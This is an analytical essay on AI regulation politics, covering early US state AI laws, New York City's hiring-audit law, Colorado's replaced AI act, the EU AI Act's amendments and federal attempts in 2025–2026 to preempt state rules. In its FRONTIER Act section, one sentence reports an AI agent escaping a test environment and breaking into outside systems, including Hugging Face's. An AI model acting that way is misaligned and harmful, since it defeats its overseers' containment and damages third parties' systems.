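Regulators and courts can also reuse a clause that drew wide attention when it passed. Publishers and technology companies fought over Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, while few people noticed Article 4. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges in the case against Google to focus on Article 15. He thinks a chatbot may infringe a publisher's right under that article if its answers follow the wording of a news story so closely that readers no longer need the original. If the judges agree, Article 15 will restrict chatbots' answers, while Article 4 will continue to allow companies to train on the same stories unless the publisher has opted out.

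## What became of the first AI laws

Between 2019 and 2022, several states passed laws specifically for AI, while judges and regulators were applying older provisions to it. Few voters noticed, and Republicans and Democrats often voted the same way. The parties have agreed less since, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) tries to explain why.

### Where the parties agreed

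In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices (about 2%) answered, though they came from 44 states. No office replied from California, Nevada or Texas, which were among the first states to legislate on self-driving cars.

Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 96% wanted it carefully managed. The parties differed over how formal the rules should be and over uses of AI in fields where they already disagreed.

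| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Governments should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps between the parties of around 18 percentage points or more. The gaps over formal regulation, policing and weapons are that large. The smaller gaps don't prove that the parties agreed, because a survey of this size would usually miss a real difference of ten points. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

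Jacobson and colleagues then traced how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed their AI laws. They looked for four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool a bill uses, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the issue falls under.

Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that such software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the software considered race, and a representative of defence lawyers said the existing bail system was the real injustice. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a simpler one that let the public inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. The American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail and would lose business if courts released more people without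 it, helped draft and amend the bill. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union then described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in its Medicaid health programme. Legislators who had been arguing about criminal justice began to treat the bill as one about government software, and passed it unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, in which advocates steer an issue into whichever policy area offers the least resistance. It differs from the search for a friendlier venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe, because the same committee can keep the bill while its members come to see it as being about a different subject. AI suited this tactic because it did not yet belong to an established policy area.

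Colorado's legislators split along party lines in 2021 over algorithms in insurance. A year later, some of the same Republicans voted for a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools as well as policing. Six academics supported that bill, and the only two witnesses against it came from a security trade association and Clearview AI.

Of the 19 AI measures that states enacted from 2019 to 2022, six set rules. Most of the others created study groups, promoted AI or built up government expertise. Jacobson and colleagues examined five of the six that set rules. Their study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show which triggers stop a bill.

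Some of the agreement between Republicans and Democrats may have been shallow. Republicans may have accepted light rules because those rules approved the use of AI with little burden and might prevent stronger ones. Democrats may have accepted the same rules as a first step. The later history of these laws gives some idea of which side judged better.

### Illinois adds to its law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 requires employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews to tell applicants, explain how the system works and get their consent. A House committee approved the bill without debate. Three witnesses registered their support, two of them representing the Chamber of Commerce. One Democrat, Representative Flowers, warned that notice alone could give employers cover to use the software without doing anything about discrimination.

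In 2021 legislators required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview. The requirement had no enforcement provisions, yet a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. In 2024 the legislature went further and amended the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, effective January 2026.

The 2019 act set no penalty and gave applicants no express right to sue. When applicants sued the interview company HireVue, they relied on the state's 2008 biometric privacy act instead. The early AI law has therefore survived with little visible effect, while legislators have put stronger rules in other laws. In this case of layering, the added rules strengthened the policy rather than weakening it.

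### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 resembles the hiring-software example used earlier to explain increasing returns. An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law became final in December 2021, the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration. The city gave enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had no expertise in AI or discrimination and received no new money for the task, its commissioner told the City Council (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

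The department held two rounds of rulemaking and postponed enforcement twice before beginning it in July 2023. Most of the argument was about the phrase "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which determines which tools the law covers. Under the final rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and experience 30% each therefore needs an audit, while a competitor that gives the same software's score 30% and the interview 40% doesn't.

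*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments from the last round and interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups often asked the department to delete "substantially assist" because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry asked to keep it, and the department did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Labour unions were barely represented in the comments. This is quiet politics over a definition, and the evidence is fairly direct because the comments record what each side wanted before the department decided.

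To measure compliance, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, about 3%. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which.

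Later searches found more audits, but still few. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had located 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though not all such software would count under the law.

The published results may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, the level below which federal agencies usually suspect discrimination. Now suppose 20 more applicants, all women the tool rejected, left the question about sex blank. Counting them lowers the women's rate to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67.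 Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this sort could push many of the tools below 0.8. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly, but a bad published score could help someone sue them, so employers with poor results have a reason not to publish.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. The department waits for complaints, and applicants seldom know enough to make one. Mayuga said in 2025 that the department had not received many.

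Increasing returns depend on people adapting to a rule, and few employers have adapted to this one. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money, and two said that broader consulting paid better. The law created a new auditing trade, as the theory would predict, but so far the trade is too small to have much lobbying power.

AI regulation has since drawn more public attention. In October 2026 the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI, with technology companies, worker advocates and former AI researchers among the witnesses, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has emphasised enforcing existing laws. The council was considering ten AI bills. In Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial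 Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that several had overly broad definitions and argued that businesses should know the standards before enforcement begins. The dispute over Local Law 144 was also about definitions, but far fewer people followed it.

### Colorado keeps one law and replaces another

Colorado's 2021 insurance law faced more initial opposition than the Illinois and New York laws. It requires insurers to test whether their data and algorithms discriminate unfairly and to report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The bill received no Republican support, but the state's insurance regulator applied the law to life insurers in November 2023 and extended the rules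 to car and health insurers in 2025.

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was much broader, covering "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act also required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Legislators passed it within a month of its introduction, at the end of the session. AI was a prominent subject by then, but few voters can have known much about a bill that moved so quickly. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

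Colorado legislators first postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI act from February to June 2026. Companies criticised its cost, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the attorney general had also said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, and that a presidential order against state AI laws added to the pressure. Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

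SB 189 drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still document their systems, keep records and tell people when automated tools are involved, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law makes special arrangements for insurers, lenders and health organisations, but it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

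Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement, SB 189, which passed with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Both parties had also accepted notice and disclosure in Illinois in 2019. SB 189 covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, so its reach will depend on how regulators and judges interpret that phrase. New York's experience with "substantially assist" suggests that employers may try to interpret it before regulators and judges do.

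### The EU's AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU adopted the final text in June 2024. Specialists followed the draft closely, but most voters didn't. An earlier consultation had drawn 1,215 responses, 406 of them from individuals, in a union of about 450 million people.

The Commission sorted AI systems by purpose. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to put heavy duties on high-risk systems. These were AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems in eight areas, including hiring, credit, policing and border control. Chatbots would have to tell users they were machines. Most other systems would have no new duties.

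ChatGPT was hard to place in this scheme because a general-purpose model can draft both job advertisements and love letters. National governments had started working on the problem in late 2021 but left most of the detail for later. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of the models themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for voluntary codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had start-ups building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

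In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a binding chapter on general-purpose models for the EU's AI Act. Makers of these models must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs from text and data mining. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

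| | Draft, 2021 | Act, 2024 | After amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Four | Eight | Two more, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk areas | Eight, plus product safety | The same eight, with exemptions for minor tasks | Kept, with machinery under its own law |
| General-purpose models | No rules | A separate chapter | Chapter kept |
| Start of rules for the eight areas | Two years after the act takes effect | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

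The eight areas kept much the same headings, even though members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 3,000 amendments. This is partly because only the Commission can propose most EU laws, so Parliament and the governments amended its text rather than starting from their own. The Commission's categories were also general enough that negotiators could add to them. The burst of attention produced a new chapter next to the old scheme, which looks more like layering than the replacement of a settled arrangement that Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

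The Commission also proposed the next change, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and were the first formal changes to the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules had been due to start six days later. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

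The amendments also removed machinery from the act's direct scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and gave some medium-sized companies relief previously reserved for smaller ones. But they tightened one part of the act. From 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban followed an outcry the previous winter over sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. That harm was easier for the public to understand than a conformity assessment for industrial machinery.

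### The part left to standards committees

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and training data that is sufficiently representative, but it doesn't give numbers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards with the details. Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft them in a joint committee. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has published a standard's reference in its official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

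A standards committee may decide how a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must measure errors for women and men, and which records it must keep. A regulator who finds the method too weak would first have to overcome the presumption that a firm following the standard complies with the law. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that such standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

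Hardly any voters follow this work. Companies have the most reason to send people, since the drafting takes years and the rules will bind their products. The EU pays for a few organisations to represent consumers and workers, but they have far fewer experts to spare. Culpepper would expect business to do well under these conditions, but that doesn't show that the standards favour industry.

The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the act's high-risk rules. The Commission first proposed to let the start date depend partly on when standards and other guidance were ready. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, so the rules for the eight areas will now apply from December 2027 whether or not the committee has finished.

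### Laws revised before they started

Colorado replaced its AI act 47 days before it was due to apply, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules six days before their start date. Both had allowed roughly two years between passing the law and applying it. During that time companies could argue about compliance costs, while nobody had yet benefited from the law. Some firms had spent money preparing, but too little to make the rules hard to change. Section 230, by contrast, applied as soon as President Clinton signed it, and a federal appeals court interpreted it broadly within two years.

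Cost and breadth probably also mattered. Illinois's notice rule and New York's audits may have lasted only because they are cheap or easy to avoid. Colorado's insurance law is harder to explain that way, since insurers fought it and regulators later extended it. But it applied to only one industry, which already had a specialised regulator. The 2024 act gave employers, lenders, hospitals and software companies a common reason to object.

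There are only a handful of these laws, and the oldest are seven years old. Ragusa found that the risk that a landmark federal law will be repealed rises for about a decade, then falls. Illinois's 2019 act won't be ten years old until 2029, and no company has yet had to comply with Colorado's replacement law or the EU's high-risk rules.

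## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The presidential order that added to the pressure on Colorado was one of several federal attempts since May 2025 to override state AI laws. Governors, parents and campaigners noticed these attempts while Congress was still deciding, whereas most people noticed Section 230 and the self-driving statutes only after lawmakers had adopted them. The attempts therefore offer some evidence of how public attention affects a rule before it becomes law.

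### The moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The main exceptions were laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like anything else. New York City would probably have had to stop enforcing its rules on hiring audits, and Colorado its rules on insurance.

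Putting the moratorium in the budget bill helped it at first but later left it open to amendments. Congress passed the budget through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats couldn't block the bill by refusing to end debate. But everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and senators can force votes on as many amendments as they like. To meet the spending requirement, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Negotiators later shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup.

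The moratorium became less popular with legislators, state officials and advocacy groups over time, News From The States reported. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress opposing it. Parents whose children had died from online harms also asked senators to remove it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Some Republican senators thought their own states' AI laws were useful and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

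Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on the weaker version of the moratorium but then withdrew her support. She said it could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium through an amendment she sponsored with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Cantwell said afterwards that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes and pass laws on self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

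Even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, so the 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators had opposed it. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so four Republicans voting with all the Democrats would have been enough to strike it. Once its supporters knew they had lost, they had little reason to go on record in its favour. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. With a margin that narrow, Republican leaders could hardly risk losing votes over a side issue.

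### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of a national standard next tried the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, so sponsors use it to carry measures that might not pass alone, as they did with the 2018 export reform and the 2020 definition of AI. Few voters had noticed those clauses. In November 2025, however, President Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard, and opponents of the moratorium were already alert. Republican leaders never released an agreed text, so it is unclear how much state law the standard would have overridden. In early December they gave up on including it in the bill. The bill that Congress passed that month dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

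On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

A president can't cancel a state law by order. Preemption must come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so the task force must persuade judges that a particular state law conflicts with one of these. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal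 regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November 2026, no court had settled the question.

Trump's order may have had an effect without a court ruling, since Colorado replaced its 2024 act while the Justice Department and xAI were both suing. But Governor Polis had wanted changes to the act long before the order.

After losing in the Senate, supporters of the moratorium got some of what they wanted from the White House through an executive order, a change of venue like those Baumgartner and Jones describe. Opponents couldn't use public attention to block the order because it needed no votes, but the next president can revoke it. On 20 March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

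### A three-year override

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws and ordinary lawsuits would have continued, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office.

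Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. They would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at immediate risk. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

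It was unclear which state laws the draft would override. Trahan's office said it would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office said the laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override the recent Illinois law or California's. Because Trahan sponsored the draft, her office's account is the better guide, at least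 to what the drafters intended.

The drafters also borrowed from the laws they meant to replace. California's SB 53 already used the same $500 million threshold and reporting deadlines, and it defined a catastrophe the same way, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. California's choices might therefore have survived in federal law even if Congress had overridden SB 53.

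Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum they set into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, said federal preemption was a "non-starter". Many companies wanted a single national rule, but the industry group NetChoice objected to the draft's audits, which it feared could expose trade secrets.

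### From a ceiling to a floor

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. It allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

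The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reports. The clause was aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), although the word "new" might suggest that states could keep the laws they already had. California's law on training data would probably have survived, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the improvements but still opposed the override, and noted that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

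That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Kingdon would call this a focusing event. The June draft already contained the main parts of the FRONTIER Act, so the incident didn't produce them, but it gave legislators a new reason to care about them.

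By September, senators from both parties were pressing for votes on AI bills (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Eleven AI bills had left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee.

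Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but let states keep more protective ones. The June draft, for example, would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents and prevented New York from enforcing its own 72-hour deadline. If the 15-day deadline were instead a minimum standard, New York could keep its shorter one.

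It is less clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective when it covers more companies but requires less of each. A court or an agency could decide by interpreting a short phrase, as New York City's department did with "substantially assist".

| Attempt | Vehicle | What it would have barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Budget bill | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years, later five | The Senate removed it |
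| National standard, late 2025 | Defence bill | No agreed text | Leaders left it out |
| Executive Order 14365 | Presidential order | Nothing directly, but it allows lawsuits and withholds funds | In force, with no court ruling on its theory |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | The FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Separate bill | New duties on developers in three areas | Still in committee |
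| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Proposed separate bill | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Trahan has published a summary |

Two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the House discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would also leave stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

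### Concern in polls

Polls in late 2026 found widespread unease about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

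None of these questions measured whether AI would change which candidate people choose. Someone can worry about AI and still vote on prices or immigration, and Gallup's list of most important problems, where computers and technology got 1%, suggests that many would. AP-NORC's question also doesn't show which level of government people trust. A respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a strict national law that replaces state ones, or might want states free to act because Congress hasn't.

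These polls came more than a year after the Senate voted on the moratorium, so they can't explain the result. Lobbying numbers don't explain it either, since business did most of the AI lobbying in 2025 and parts of the industry wanted the moratorium.

Politicians are behaving as if the issue could cost them votes. In a series on the 2028 election in Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Transformer, Representative Nathaniel Moran argued that Republicans must answer voters' worries about AI to win, and Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028. The newsletter's poll found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Fear of losing votes may be enough to change how legislators act, even without proof that AI decided the last election.

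### Blocking a rule and writing one

The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, and at least one member who voted for the bill didn't know it contained the moratorium. The Senate rejected the moratorium less than six weeks later, after governors and campaigners had publicised it. Public attention seems to have affected the result, but the two chambers also voted on different questions. House members had to accept or reject the whole budget, while senators could vote on the moratorium alone. Some House members might also have voted against it in a separate vote.

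Public attention was one of several things working against the moratorium. The Republican governors were powerful, were defending their own authority, and might have persuaded senators without any news coverage. Congress has also failed to override state rules when there was little public attention, as with the 2017 bills on self-driving cars.

There is better evidence that opposition influenced the content of later proposals. Sponsors first proposed a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws, then a three-year ban on laws about AI development, then a ban covering three subjects, and Trahan now accepts stronger state laws. That trend, like the Senate vote, fits Culpepper's account better than Callander's. But Trahan made her latest change after her party had won the House and needed less Republican support there, so the election may also explain it.

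Those who opposed the override don't agree on what should replace it. Roy objects to federal preemption altogether, the unions want protection for workers, and safety groups want audits that NetChoice dislikes. They could all oppose the same clause, but a new law needs enough support for a single text to pass every veto point. In September three senators had competing AI proposals with no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Of the three major frontier proposals in December, only the SAFE AI Act had Republican support, from a single backer.

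Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without a new law. In June Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Delay also favours the existing state laws. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. By then, frontier developers would have been following California's SB 53 for two and a half years.

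## Should AI rules be settled before the public pays attention?

People who want Congress to pass a good AI law in 2027 disagree about whether public attention will help them. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the research institute Carnegie, argues that it often won't. He thinks policymakers should settle the rules that need precision while few voters are watching. His critics reply that rules settled quietly favour people who already have money and access to policymakers.

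### Leicht's case for acting early

Leicht expects voters to learn that AI is important well before they learn how it affects them. Its benefits, such as faster drug discovery, are spread thinly and hard to trace to AI, while a local round of layoffs is easy to see. The dangers he considers most serious, such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, may appear with little warning. If unemployment rises for some other reason, he expects people to blame AI for that too.

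He thinks politicians will then attach AI to causes they already care about. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of large corporations, now wants a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley has extended his criticism of big technology companies to AI labs. How strict the rules become would then depend more on inflation and the national mood than on whether the rules work.

Leicht recommends different tactics for different subjects. Large-scale help for workers who lose their jobs to AI can't pass without public support, so advocates should prepare proposals that politicians will want to adopt once voters demand action. For example, they could persuade politicians that a higher corporate income tax would be as popular as a tax on AI use, and better policy. Frontier safety rules and international treaties need more precision. He thinks a clumsy safety rule could be worse than none,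 for instance if it led companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. He wants industry and its critics to compromise early on these subjects and to use their political spending to discourage politicians from campaigning on them.

Leicht accepts that public attention is good for stopping proposals, such as the moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks it is much less useful for writing a law, because the moratorium's opponents only had to agree that they disliked it. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that members of a mass movement commit to specific demands and treat any change as betrayal. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

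Leicht's argument assumes that rules are more precise when few people are watching, and the early AI laws give little support for that. New York City's rule on hiring software and Colorado's 2024 act both drew little public attention, yet employers can easily avoid the first, and legislators replaced the second before it took effect. EU negotiators wrote their chapter on general-purpose models when AI was constantly in the news, and it survived the 2026 amendments. He could answer that Colorado's law failed because its sponsors hadn't first reached a compromise with industry. Three cases can't settle the matter, but they do show that low attention doesn't guarantee careful drafting.

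### The democratic objection

Leicht's plan would delay the public's say over AI, and he admits that this troubles him. He argues that voters elect representatives to work on problems and can judge the results afterwards. He would give policymakers until at least the next presidential election to produce a body of work. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht says the best time to get something passed is between the 2026 midterms and the presidential primaries.

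This is a reasonable defence of legislators who work on a dull bill, which they do routinely, but a weaker defence of spending money to stop politicians from raising a subject. Voters can't judge a record they haven't heard of, and few had heard of Section 230 during its first twenty years. By the time voters hear of a rule, companies may also have built products around it.

Insiders also may not be able to keep attention low. The moratorium on state laws was notorious within six weeks of passing the House. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to another of Leicht's articles, cites research by Blue Rose, an opinion research group, which found that AI was gaining importance with voters faster than any other issue. It started from a low level, however, and *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* notes that voters widely dislike AI but rank it low among their concerns,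 while a third put the economy first. In *how ai becomes a political crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from before the midterms, Leicht himself expected both parties to enter 2027 feeling that they had to act on AI, which would leave little time to settle rules quietly.

### The case for raising attention

Leicht's critics doubt that quiet bargaining would produce the careful compromise he wants. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how people working on AI safety relied for years on private contact with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build powerful systems. The article argues that this caused public distrust and left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.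 Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told the newsletter that Congress will address AI one way or another, and the organised groups that take part will shape the law.

Some politicians also want public support before they act. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the campaign group PauseAI but said she couldn't act without such support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests building public support around everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It uses survey data from five countries to identify two groups who respond well to this approach and are more likely to take part in campaigns. Leicht worries that people who demand action on jobs or data centres will get laws about jobs or data centres, and that advocates concerned about catastrophe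 will have spent their credibility on them.

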